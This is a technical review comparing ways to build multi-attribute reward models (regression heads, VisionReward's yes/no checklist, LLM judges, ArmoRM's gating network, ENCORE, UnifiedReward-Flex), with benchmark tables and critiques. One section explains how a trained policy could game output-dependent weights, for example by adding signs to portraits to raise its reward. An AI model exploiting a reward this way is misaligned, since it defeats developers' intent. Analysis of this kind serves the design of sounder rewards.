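A regression head is a small layer on top of a language model that outputs a number. The model reads a prompt and an answer and represents them as a long vector h. For attribute k, the head then computes

rₖ = uₖ · h + cₖ

where training chooses the vector uₖ and the constant cₖ, along with the parameters of the model underneath, to bring rₖ as close as possible to the human ratings. For HelpSteer, about 200 annotators rated four answers to each of some 10,000 prompts, judging every answer on its own from 0 to 4. The successor, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe in *HelpSteer2*, has only two answers per prompt but at least three annotators per answer, and the team discarded about half of all the ratings to improve their quality.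 A reward model with five outputs, trained on the remaining 21,362 answers, reached 92.0 percent on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better of two answers. That was the best result on the leaderboard in June 2024.

A separate output for verbosity lets a developer leave length out of the reward. Wang, Dong and colleagues did this by training policies with a fixed reward of 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. The ratings also give the scores an absolute meaning that Bradley–Terry scores lack, though GRPO does not use it. All five outputs are computed from the same h, so if h misrepresents an answer, several scores can be wrong together.

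Another method is to have a vision-language model answer a set of yes/no questions about each picture. VisionReward, the most fully documented example, has 61 questions for images. It needs human answers to the questions to train the model, and human choices between pairs of pictures to set each question's weight.

A developer can also prompt a general judge separately for each attribute, which requires no training data. *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025) has a judge grade search results for exactness, coverage, topicality and contextual fit, and combines the four grades into one relevance label. The labels were more lenient than people's, but ranking search systems by them gave almost the same order as ranking by human labels, with a correlation of 0.99. Such a ranking averages over many results, though, and single grades can be much more reliable for some criteria than for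 others. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that judges of chat dialogues had a reliability of 0.70 to 0.87 for naturalness, coherence and engagingness but only 0.34 to 0.53 for understandability. Longer descriptions of the criteria made the scores considerably more consistent.

Finally, ordinary code can score some attributes, as it did for lettering and counting in *Flow-GRPO*. Code always gives the same output the same score, but it may measure something other than the attribute in question. When Wang, Dong and colleagues evaluated their finished models in 2023, they measured verbosity by counting characters and complexity by the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

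0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Their annotators, by contrast, rated complexity as intellectual depth, meaning how much expertise it takes to write the answer. A rambling complaint in long sentences gets a higher grade level than a terse mathematical proof, even though the proof takes more expertise to write.

| Method | Input | Output | Human data | Calls for 8 outputs, 5 attributes |
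|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression heads | Prompt and output | One number per attribute | Ratings of every attribute | 8 |
| Yes/no battery | Prompt, output and question | Yes or no | Answers to the questions, choices between pairs | 8 per question |
| Judge, one attribute per call | Prompt, output and criterion | One grade | None | 40 |
| Judge, all attributes in one call | Prompt, output and rubric | One grade per attribute | None | 8 |
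| Code | Output, sometimes a target | A number | None | 0 |

### VisionReward

*VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates images on five dimensions: alignment with the prompt, composition, quality, fidelity, and safety. These are divided into 18 sub-dimensions, with 61 yes/no questions in total. The questions are unevenly distributed; in an earlier version of the paper (2024), fidelity, which covers fine detail and the human body, has 25 questions, while alignment has one. For video, there are nine dimensions and 64 questions, including some on stability, motion and physics.

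Annotators chose one of several graded options for each sub-dimension, and Xu and colleagues converted the options into answers to yes/no questions, most of which form ordered series. For example, one question is whether the details are "relatively refined" and another is whether they are "not coarse". A finely detailed picture should get yes to both, an ordinary one yes only to the second, and a coarse one no to both. Together, the answers form a graded scale on which the step from coarse to ordinary can count for more than the step from ordinary to refined.

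The annotators produced about 3 million answers for 48,000 images. Many questions had mostly yes or mostly no answers, so the team selected roughly equal numbers of each for every question. This left 97,680 questions about 40,743 images, which the team used to fine-tune the vision-language model CogVLM2. In a test described in the 2024 version, the resulting model answered between 79 and 84 percent of questions correctly on four image dimensions.

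The reward is a weighted sum of the answers,

R = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where xᵢ is 1 for yes and 0 for no

and the weights come from a logistic regression on human choices. For two pictures a and b, the model of the choice is

P(a preferred to b) = σ( Σᵢ wᵢ (xᵢᵃ − xᵢᵇ) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with a weighted checklist as the score and the same weights for every prompt. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 0.5 for rich content, 0.8 for hands without errors and 0.3 for details that are not coarse. Picture a has rich content and deformed hands, picture b has dull content and correct hands, and neither is coarse. They score 0.8 and 1.1, so the model gives a 43 percent chance that a person prefers a. If the person does prefer a, training raises the weight for rich content, lowers the weight for hands by the same amount, and leaves the weight for detail unchanged because both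 pictures got the same answer there. The weights therefore reflect which faults people overlook as well as which ones they mind.

Xu and colleagues used 44,000 pairs to fit the image weights, but far fewer would have been enough. In the 2024 version, accuracy on the HPDv2 test set was 76.5 percent with 100 pairs, 80.3 percent with 500 and 81.3 percent with 4,000, and it did not rise with 16,000.

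The table shows how often several reward models agreed with people about which of two outputs was better, leaving out ties. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 each give one overall score. MPS also learned from ratings on four dimensions, and VideoScore from ratings on five. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model used as a judge.

| Reward model | HPDv2, images | MonetBench, images | GenAI-Bench, videos up to 2 seconds | MonetBench, 6-second videos |
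|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0 | 56.5 | 72.1 | 58.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 61.6 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 73.0 | 62.5 |
| MPS | 83.5 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 58.9 |
| VideoScore | 76.8 | 52.5 | 71.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 52.7 | 54.3 | 48.3 |
| VisionReward | 81.7 | 59.5 | 74.4 | 72.1 |

For images the result is roughly a draw. VisionReward trails HPSv2 and MPS on HPDv2, a test set from the creators of HPSv2. It leads by 1.9 points on MonetBench, which Xu and colleagues built themselves, but that test has only 500 image pairs, and each figure has a standard error of at least 2.2 points. Their checklist therefore appears to be about as accurate as a good single score, which is still useful if people find the checklist easier to inspect.

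It is hard to attribute the large lead on six-second videos to decomposition, although the lead is not due to chance. HPSv2 and PickScore score still frames and cannot detect motion. VideoScore can detect motion and also splits its score into dimensions, yet it does worse than they do. A cleaner test would train CogVLM2 on the same videos to give one overall score. The closest experiment in *VisionReward* found that accuracy on GenAI-Bench rose with the number of questions. This suggests that a long checklist works better than a short one, but leaves open how either compares with no checklist.

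### Training only on pairs that agree

Xu and colleagues train generators with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead of GRPO. DPO takes pairs of outputs for the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Normally the developer picks the better output by its total score. But a video can have the higher total because it is very stable, even though it follows the prompt less well, and DPO then teaches the policy to make videos more stable and to follow prompts less well.

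Their rule, which they call MPO, keeps a pair only if the better output scores at least as high on every dimension:

Rₐ(k) ≥ R_b(k) for every dimension k

Here R(k) is the weighted sum of the answers within dimension k. If one video scores 0.9 for stability and 0.2 for alignment, and another scores 0.4 for stability and 0.5 for alignment, the rule discards the pair regardless of their total scores.

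Xu and colleagues tested the rule by training CogVideoX-5B, an open video model, on two sets of about 5,000 pairs each. They selected one set using the rule and the other using total score alone. In the second set, 1,456 of the 5,270 pairs did not meet the rule.

| VisionReward score | Original model | DPO, total score only | DPO with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
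| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Motion ("dynamic") | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation of shapes | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Overall | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

The rule prevented the loss in alignment and roughly halved the loss of motion. The videos still became more static, possibly because the rule allows ties, and pairs that tie on motion do not train the policy to preserve it. All of these scores come from VisionReward itself, so they would not reveal any fault that it overlooks. On VBench, an independent benchmark, a smaller CogVideoX model trained with the rule improved from 68.4 to 71.5 on prompts with several objects and from 55.6 to 57.6 on scenes, but fell from 24.2 to 24.0 on style.

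### Stable-Layers and the second look

*Stable-Layers* (Rowles, Boss and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a model that separates a finished picture into layers for editing, such as a person, a bridge and the scenery behind them. One picture can have many good separations, so there is no single correct answer to train on, and a judge has to supply the reward.

The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, sees each candidate separation on its own and gives five whole-number scores from 0 to 5 in a single call. The criteria are whether each layer contains one complete object, whether the edges are clean, whether the background looks plausible where objects used to be, whether the content is spread across the layers, and whether any layers are blank. The prompt describes what deserves a 0 and a 5 on each criterion, which Rowles and colleagues found necessary for consistent scores. The total, divided by 25,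 is the candidate's initial score.

These initial scores did not separate the candidates well enough. Candidates for the same picture tended to be good or bad on most criteria at once, so their totals bunched together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar bunching: two judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to answers people had rejected. If all the totals in a Stable-Layers group of 16 lie between 19 and 21, only three different rewards are possible. The judge's instructions forbid identical scores for all samples, but a judge that sees one sample per call cannot follow this instruction.

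Rowles and colleagues therefore added a second step. They arrange the group in a numbered grid, show it to the judge with the initial scores, and ask the judge to rescore each member between 0 and 1 relative to the rest of the group. The reward uses only the new scores. Scoring a group of 16 takes 17 calls to the judge, one for each member and one for the grid.

The paper attributes the benefit to restored variance within the group. As with Pref-GRPO's win rates, wider spacing between scores cannot help by itself, because GRPO's normalisation cancels it. A side-by-side comparison can help by breaking ties and ordering similar candidates more accurately, but it is not obvious how it does so here. According to the paper's appendix, the grid shows each candidate's layers recombined into one picture, although the prompt asks which candidates keep whole objects on single layers. The judge can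 hardly determine this from the combined picture, so its new scores probably depend heavily on the initial ones.

The team tested the second step with two otherwise identical runs and evaluated both on 480 pictures that neither had trained on.

| Measure | Before training | Step 200, initial scores only | Step 200, with second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background quality | 0.611 | 0.587 | 0.637 |
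| Background sharpness | 0.236 | 0.205 | 0.278 |
| Background structural similarity | 0.579 | 0.522 | 0.548 |
| Bad layers per picture (lower is better) | 1.008 | 0.658 | 0.398 |

Without the comparison step, the background got worse on all three measures. With it, quality and sharpness ended above their starting points. Both runs removed many blank or hazy layers, and neither was consistently ahead. At step 160, for example, the run without the comparison step had fewer (0.39 against 0.63). Rowles and colleagues conclude that separate scoring is enough for gross defects, while finer differences need comparison. This is plausible, but it rests on one run of each kind. The experiment also tests only the comparison step, since no run replaced the five criteria with a single overall score. The reward that worked best was a single relative score, and the five criteria affected it only through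 the totals shown to the judge.

### What makes an attribute objective

Weisz and colleagues call for "objective" attributes. The word could mean that raters agree about the attribute, that someone could check the answer, or only that the question is narrow. "Are there five fingers on each hand?" is narrow and checkable, because anyone can count the fingers. "Is the composition balanced?" is also a narrow yes/no question, but there is nothing to count, and two careful people can disagree without either being mistaken.

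Narrow wording does not guarantee agreement. In HelpSteer2, raters agreed less about the narrow attributes coherence, complexity and verbosity than about overall helpfulness. The table gives the weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as much as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

| Attribute | Kappa, initial ratings | Kappa, final data | Correlation with helpfulness |
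|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 | 0.060 |

The final figures favor helpfulness, because Wang, Dong and colleagues removed answers on which raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness, but the order was similar in the initial ratings. The low kappa for coherence can be explained by how little the answers varied in coherence. Nearly all were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, so there was little real difference to agree about. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the variance of one rater's error at 0.24 for coherence and 0.34 for helpfulness, so the raters were more precise about coherence.

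Developers can also create agreement by teaching annotators shared conventions. The annotators for VisionReward received training and a manual with more than ten examples for each judgment, and their yes/no answers matched 89 percent of the time. However, chance alone can produce high agreement when most answers to a question are the same. If 90 percent of the answers are yes, two annotators who answer at random in that proportion agree 82 percent of the time. Even agreement beyond chance may only show that annotators have learned the manual's definition of an attribute such as balance, which users of the image model may not share.

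A checkable answer is a stronger standard because it lets a developer find out when the judge is wrong, but the question can still be hard for the judge. In the test from the 2024 version of *VisionReward*, GPT-4o answered 73 percent of composition questions correctly but only 62 percent of fidelity questions, and Gemini showed a similar gap. Those were 2024 models, and the "correct" answers for composition were the annotators' answers. After fine-tuning, VisionReward scored 79 percent on composition and 81 percent on fidelity. The finger question also has awkward cases, such as a hand in a pocket or a cartoon character meant to have four fingers, so a developer would still have to write down what counts as an error.

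For a training reward, "objective" is most useful as a claim developers can test, namely that someone can establish the right answer for a sample of outputs and that the judge usually gives it. The VisionReward question "Hands no error?" can pass this test. For balance, the best available standard is agreement with people, ideally those who will use the model.

### Halo effects and shared errors

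Separate attributes are of little use if their scores rise and fall together. In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so one explains 89 percent of the variance in the other. Some of this overlap is real, since a wrong answer is seldom helpful, but shared rating errors seem to contribute too. If the errors in the two ratings were unrelated, the correlation could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If kappa is treated as the reliability ρ of one rater, the average of three raters has a reliability of 3ρ/(1 + 2ρ), or about 0.92 for both attributes, which would limit the correlation to 0.92. The observed correlation is higher, which suggests that an annotator who misjudged an answer's correctness tended to misjudge its helpfulness in the same direction.

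Psychologists call one source of such errors the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured it in 12 language models that scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on five competencies. The measure is the correlation between a judge's competency scores that remains after a statistical model removes the effects of the essay's overall quality, the difficulty of each competency and the judge's harshness. This correlation averaged 0.26 across judges and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

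These judges gave all five scores in one call. When six of the cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Scoring everything at once therefore seems to raise the correlations, although this test was exploratory and not preregistered. Trained human raters also show the halo effect. On two sets of English essays, no judge had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters, but Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved because the human figures depend heavily on how they are calculated.

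If we use these correlations as the correlation between errors in the earlier reliability formula, with five attributes, T = E and a = 0.5, separate calls raise reliability from 0.57 to 0.65. This useful gain assumes that the judge answers the questions equally well either way. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran judges both ways on nine sets of outputs with human labels and reached the same conclusions about accuracy. Separate calls may therefore make scores more distinct without making them much more accurate.

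VisionReward's dimensions also overlap. For its 2024 image experiments, the team generated eight pictures for each of 63,165 prompts, which gives 1.77 million pairs. In 760,000 of them, or 43 percent, one picture scored at least as high as the other on every dimension. If the five dimensions were unrelated and scores never tied, only one pair in 16 would qualify. Ties must account for part of the excess, particularly on the alignment dimension, which has only one question.

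Judges share many of their errors, which limits the benefit of giving different attributes to different judges. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the most confident errors of Jev, a fast classifier for rubrics. On these, three language models from different companies gave the same wrong verdict 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their errors were independent. When all four judges scored HelpSteer2 answers, they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.66) far more than with the human labels (0.31). Part of that gap comes from harsher grading, and GRPO would cancel a constant shift in scores, but the gap appeared on all seven datasets with graded scales.

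### The cost of scoring

A training step with 64 prompts, eight outputs per prompt and five attributes needs 2,560 verdicts. This takes 2,560 calls if each call scores one attribute, or 512 if each call scores all five, the same number as for a single overall score. Asking VisionReward's 61 questions about 512 pictures takes 31,232 answers.

Rao and Callison-Burch find that scoring each criterion in a separate call multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria but raises the cost far less, probably because the judge must write a verdict for each criterion either way. At the list prices they used in September 2026, 5,003 separate verdicts cost about $1.83 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $4.16 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and $20.50 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same rates, the 2,560 verdicts for one training step would cost about $0.94, $2.13 and $10.50, and 500 steps would cost between roughly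 $470 and $5,200. Longer outputs would raise these figures.

Jev belongs to a newer class of "decision models", which read an output and a whole rubric in one request and return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. It gave the same 5,003 verdicts for $0.063. In 27 accuracy comparisons with the three language models, Jev was significantly worse in four and significantly better in four. Perplexity's Decider, an open model of the same type, was worse in five and better in eight. Speed also matters because GRPO cannot compute a group's advantages until all its scores have arrived. Jev finished in 29 seconds, while the language models took between 14 minutes and an hour and three quarters, even though they ran more requests in parallel on most of the sets.

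## Setting the weights from the prompt

Suppose a judge scores two pictures for legible text, anatomy and composition. Picture A gets 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6, and B gets 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7. With equal weights, they tie at 0.67. If the prompt asked for a poster, weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 would put A ahead, 0.77 to 0.54. If it asked for a portrait, weights of 0.05, 0.65 and 0.3 would put B ahead, 0.815 to 0.55.

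The weights don't have to be exact to rank this pair correctly. If composition keeps a weight of 0.3, A scores higher whenever legible text has a weight above 0.34. In a group of two, GRPO would compute the same advantages, 0.71 and −0.71, whether the text weight was 0.4 or 0.6. Larger groups are more sensitive to the weights, because the weights also determine the spacing between scores, and some pairs will be close to a tie.

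### The same weights for every prompt

The simplest option is to fix the weights once, as HelpSteer2 and VisionReward do. Fixed weights are easy to inspect, and the policy can't change them. But they rank A and B the same way whether the prompt is for a poster or a portrait, so the ranking is wrong for one of them.

A developer still has to choose the weights. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that some earlier teams searched for the weights that did best on the benchmark itself, which risks leaking test data into the reward model. They propose calculating the weights from the ratings instead, without fitting anything to human choices.

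They chose ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes, and had the language model Llama 3 70B rate both answers in about 70,000 pairs on every rule. For each rule they then calculated the entropy of its ratings,

H = −Σ p(z) ln p(z)

where p(z) is the share of answers that got rating z. Entropy is zero if all answers get the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy turned out to be worse at picking the answer that people preferred. Across the ten rules, entropy and accuracy had a correlation of −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

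wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ), with τ = 2 by default

Suppose there are two rules and five possible grades. On the first rule, 90 percent of answers get the same grade and the rest are spread evenly over the other four, so H is 0.46. On the second, all five grades are equally common, so H is 1.61. The first rule then gets a weight of 0.64 and the second gets 0.36. On a five-grade scale, this formula can give one rule at most 2.24 times the weight of another, so the correction is fairly mild.

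Li and colleagues explain the correlation by saying that evenly spread ratings resemble random guessing. They also prove that a rule which does not rate preferred answers above rejected ones gets almost no weight when a developer fits the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. The proof is sound under its assumption that a "maximally entropic" rule is uninformative, but the two properties are different. A rule could use all five grades equally often and still always give the better answer the higher grade. A rule that gives every answer the same grade has zero entropy, so ENCORE gives it the largest weight even though it does not distinguish between any answers.

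The correlation was found for safety rules and the judges that rated them, and may not hold for other attributes. It may arise because most answers comply with most safety rules, so a rare low rating is strong evidence of a problem. Pictures vary a lot in composition, so a wide spread of ratings could simply reflect real differences in composition.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks for different ways of weighting the same ten scores. Li and colleagues compared these weightings on two reward models, initialized from the existing models Skywork and FsfairX.

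| Weights | Started from Skywork | Started from FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| All on one rule, chosen at random | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| Random | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Gating network | 86.0 | not given |
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |

ENCORE came first both times, but in the Skywork column, most of its advantage over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, where it scored 91.9 against 79.4. On the other four, the two methods differ by at most two points. In the FsfairX column, random weights beat equal weights by 2.9 points, about the same as ENCORE's lead over equal weights in the Skywork column. Differences of this size may therefore depend more on the model than on the weighting rule. The experiments also measure only the reward model's accuracy, and no policy was trained on the result.

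### ArmoRM's gating network

The gating network in that table follows the design of ArmoRM, the reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues published in 2024. ArmoRM calculates a new set of weights for every prompt.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which a team including most of them had already trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. They froze this model and added 19 regression heads, which they fitted to ratings from eight datasets, all rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Few answers had ratings on every attribute, so the loss ignored the missing ones. Five heads predict the HelpSteer attributes, five predict ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset, five concern computer code, and one concerns safety. The other three predict overall scores, as does one of the UltraFeedback heads. ArmoRM is therefore only partly a decomposed reward, because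 its gating network can put much of the weight on these overall scores.

Most of the 19 scores rose with the length of the answer. A weighted sum with positive weights would inherit this bias, so ArmoRM first corrects each score:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · r_verbosity

The developers chose each λₖ so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with the verbosity score across the answers in UltraFeedback. If λ for helpfulness is 0.6, a long answer that scores 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.8 for verbosity drops to 0.22, while a shorter one that scores 0.6 and 0.4 drops to 0.36 and now ranks higher. The same λ applies to every prompt, including requests for detailed explanations, where length may be a real advantage. It also removes the correlation only for answers like those in UltraFeedback, and a policy's answers may become less like them during training.

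The gating network then sets the weights. Its input is the vector that the frozen model has computed by the last token of the prompt. The model reads from left to right, so this vector cannot contain any information about the answer. The gating network has three hidden layers of 1,024 units and returns one raw number zₖ per attribute. A softmax function turns these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

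wₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

For example, raw outputs of 1.8, 0 and 1.1 give the poster weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores.

Nobody tells the network which attributes matter for which prompts. It learns this from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, with everything else in ArmoRM frozen. The probability of the recorded choice is

P = σ( β · (R_chosen − R_rejected) )

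where β is a scaling factor that starts at 100 and is trained along with the network. Scores between 0 and 1 often differ by very little, and with β at 100 a lead of 0.02 already corresponds to a probability of 88 percent.

Each preference pair changes the raw output for attribute k in proportion to wₖ(dₖ − D), where dₖ is the preferred answer's lead on that attribute and D is its lead in the combined reward. Suppose the weights are equal and someone prefers picture A for a poster. A leads by 0.5 on text but trails by 0.4 on anatomy and 0.1 on composition, so D is zero. For similar prompts, training raises the weight on text, lowers the weight on anatomy by almost as much, and lowers the weight on composition slightly.

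The weights can only be as good as these choices, and many of the choices did not come from people. About a third of the roughly one million pairs used to train ArmoRM's gating network come from UltraFeedback, whose ratings GPT-4 produced. Developers turn those ratings into pairs by comparing either the overall scores or the averages of the four attribute ratings. On these pairs, the network is partly learning the formula that produced the labels.

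Here are the results on the four main categories of RewardBench, with a simple average. (ArmoRM's original paper also counts a fifth category at half weight, which puts ArmoRM at 89.0 and its starting model at 83.6.)

| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model that ArmoRM starts from | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
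| QRM | 97.2 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 98.0 | 91.2 |
| HelpSteer2 model with 340 billion parameters | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 | 92.0 |

ArmoRM performed nearly as well as a model more than 40 times its size. It gained about 11 points over its starting model on both Chat Hard and Reasoning, and lost 2.5 on Chat. But Wang, Xiong and colleagues introduced the 19 heads, the verbosity correction, the gating network and a great deal of new data together, and did not test the gating network separately. The closest thing to a separate test is in *ENCORE*, where a gating network beat equal weights by only half a point with the same ten scores. That comparison used only safety prompts, for which the best weights may hardly vary. A gating network can help more when the prompts range from code to medical advice, but neither experiment measures how much.

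### Two successors

Dorka's QRM, introduced in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024), keeps ArmoRM's frozen model, its 19 attributes and a gating network that takes only the prompt as input, but changes the heads to predict 19 quantiles for each attribute, from 0.05 to 0.95. The 0.05 quantile is the rating that an answer should fall below only 5 percent of the time. For an estimate q of the quantile at level τ and an actual rating y, the loss is τ(y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y is below q. At τ = 0.05, an estimate that is too high adds 19 times as much loss as one that is too low by the same amount.

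Dorka penalises risky answers by defining the reward as the expected value of −e^(−λr), where r is the answer's rating. Low ratings reduce this reward more than high ratings increase it. With λ = 2, an answer certain to be rated 0.5 has a reward of −0.37, while an answer with an even chance of being rated 0 or 1 has a reward of −0.57, although its average rating is the same.

QRM averages the attributes' quantiles using weights set from the prompt, which can hide a conflict between attributes. If an answer is certain to get 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, equal weights give 0.5 at every quantile, the same result as for an answer certain to get 0.5 on both. The combined distribution shows risk only when the ratings for an individual attribute are uncertain.

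QRM scores 0.4 points higher than ArmoRM on RewardBench. Dorka also used QRM to train two policies with RLOO, a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, compares answers to the same prompt. The policy trained with the risk-averse reward ended with higher values at the low quantiles and about the same expected reward as the other policy. These measurements also came from QRM, so they show that the policy learned to raise its QRM scores. This is weaker evidence than human raters finding fewer bad answers would be.

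*Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents VL-MDR, a model with a different kind of gating network. It scores answers to questions about images on 21 dimensions, such as counting objects, reading diagrams and protecting privacy. Unlike ArmoRM, which gives every attribute some weight, VL-MDR picks the three most relevant dimensions for each question and image and gives the other 18 a weight of zero. A second network divides the weight among the chosen three.

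VL-MDR also learns relevance from explicit labels. Three large vision-language models each named the three most relevant dimensions for an image and question, and judged which of two answers was better. Chen and colleagues kept an example only if the models agreed with one another and with the original preference, which left 321,000 of 414,000 pairs. This makes the data cleaner but probably removes many of the hard cases. Choosing exactly three dimensions can also leave out a relevant one. If privacy is left out, an answer that reveals someone's address receives no privacy penalty.

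On VL-RewardBench, VL-MDR chose the right answer 73.1 percent of the time, against 73.0 percent for Skywork-VL-Reward, a model of similar size that gives a single score. VL-MDR was better on general questions (71.3 against 65.8) and reasoning (69.1 against 60.9) but worse at detecting hallucinations (75.2 against 79.8). The two models were trained on different data, so dynamic weighting may not have caused these differences.

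### What happens if the output can change the weights

ENCORE uses the same weights for all prompts. ArmoRM, QRM and VL-MDR compute them from the prompt, which for VL-MDR includes the image the user asks about. The outputs in a GRPO group share a prompt, so each of these four methods gives them all the same weights. Some other methods use the output to set the weights, so the weights can differ within a group.

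For two outputs i and j, the gap in reward splits exactly into two parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Σₖ w̄ₖ (rᵢₖ − rⱼₖ) + Σₖ r̄ₖ (wᵢₖ − wⱼₖ)

A bar marks the average over the two outputs. The sum on the left comes from differences in attribute scores. The sum on the right comes from differences in the weights, so it is zero when the weights depend only on the prompt.

Weights set from the prompt can still be wrong, and the error is then the same for every picture in the group. Suppose a gating network gives a portrait prompt the weights for a poster. Under those weights, a gain of 0.1 in legible text offsets a loss of 0.6 in anatomy, so training will not discourage badly drawn hands when the lettering is slightly crisper. The error does not average out over more pictures, and it probably affects other portrait prompts too, because similar prompts have similar vectors. But the policy can still earn reward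 only by raising attribute scores, though they may be the wrong ones.

If the weights depend on the output, the policy can also earn reward by changing the weights. Suppose two portraits have the same attribute scores as picture A (0.9, 0.5 and 0.6), but one has a shop sign in the background. A judge that looks at the picture before setting the weights might use the poster weights because of the sign's lettering, which would give that portrait a reward of 0.77. The other would get the portrait weights and a reward of 0.55. In a group of these two, the picture with the sign has an advantage of 0.71, so training would put more signs into portraits. In general, such a reward favours outputs that shift weight onto the attributes they already score well on.

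Looking at the outputs can still be useful, because a judge can't tell from a prompt for a street scene that one of the pictures will contain a person with three arms. A developer can get some of this benefit by showing the judge the whole group of outputs and asking for one set of weights to apply to all of them. The policy could still influence those weights, but no output could gain an advantage over the others by having its own.

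ArmoRM counts earlier turns in a conversation as part of the prompt, so in a long conversation the weights may depend partly on text the policy wrote. Answers in a group still share the same weights if they all continue the same conversation.

### Criteria written for each prompt

A gating network can only choose among attributes listed in advance, whereas a language model can write new criteria for each request. In CARMO, by Gupta and colleagues, a language model writes criteria for the user's query and then scores answers against them. These criteria can still vary within a group of answers to the same prompt, because random sampling will produce somewhat different lists if the model writes a new one for each answer. Writing one list for the whole group avoids this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) avoids it by preparing a rubric for every prompt before training. Gupta and colleagues evaluated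 CARMO as a judge and used its verdicts to build preference data for fine-tuning. Neither use tests the criteria against a policy that is being trained to satisfy them.

UnifiedReward-Flex, from *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), has been tested in that way. It is a vision-language model that compares two pictures or two videos. For pictures, it always considers three dimensions: fidelity to the prompt, visual quality and aesthetics. It writes its own finer criteria under each dimension and can add new dimensions. It added "Narrative & Interaction", for example, for a picture of a child healing a wounded kirin, a mythical animal. It names a winner on each dimension and an overall winner.

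The criteria depend on the two outputs being compared as well as the prompt, which gives the model a lot of latitude in choosing them. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked for a video of a woman pouring water, with the camera held still. One video moved the camera, and the other kept it still but had unconvincing water. UnifiedReward-Flex added a criterion about the physics of pouring under fidelity to the prompt and another about the realism of the water under visual quality. The video with the better water won on both dimensions, even though it had broken an explicit instruction. Many people might agree with the verdict, but the water counted twice, and the method doesn't fix how much an instruction should count.

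For training, Wang, Zang and colleagues use the win rates from Pref-GRPO. They draw nine pictures per prompt and compare all 36 pairs. Each picture gets a win rate on each of the three permanent dimensions, which they average, and a separate win rate for the overall verdicts. They convert both into advantages and combine them:

A = α · A_dimensions + (1 − α) · A_overall, with α = 0.7

Newly invented dimensions do not appear in every comparison, so they can influence the reward only through the overall verdict. This makes the experiments with α informative. The next table covers the training of FLUX.1-dev. UnifiedReward-Think, the model that UnifiedReward-Flex was built from, works through a fixed checklist. (A different judge scored UniGenBench here, so the figures are not comparable with those for Pref-GRPO.)

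| Reward in training | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 59.4 | 48.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 68.9 | 50.1 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, overall verdict only (α = 0) | 71.1 | 50.3 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, three permanent dimensions only (α = 1) | 73.4 | 51.6 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, both (α = 0.7) | 74.0 | 51.4 |

The full method beat the fixed checklist by 5.1 points on UniGenBench. Its biggest gain was in rendering text, where it scored 59.2 against 45.1. Most of the improvement remains without the overall verdict, and therefore without any invented dimensions: removing them lowers the score by half a point on one benchmark and raises it by 0.2 on the other. Removing the three permanent dimensions lowers the UniGenBench score by 2.8 points.

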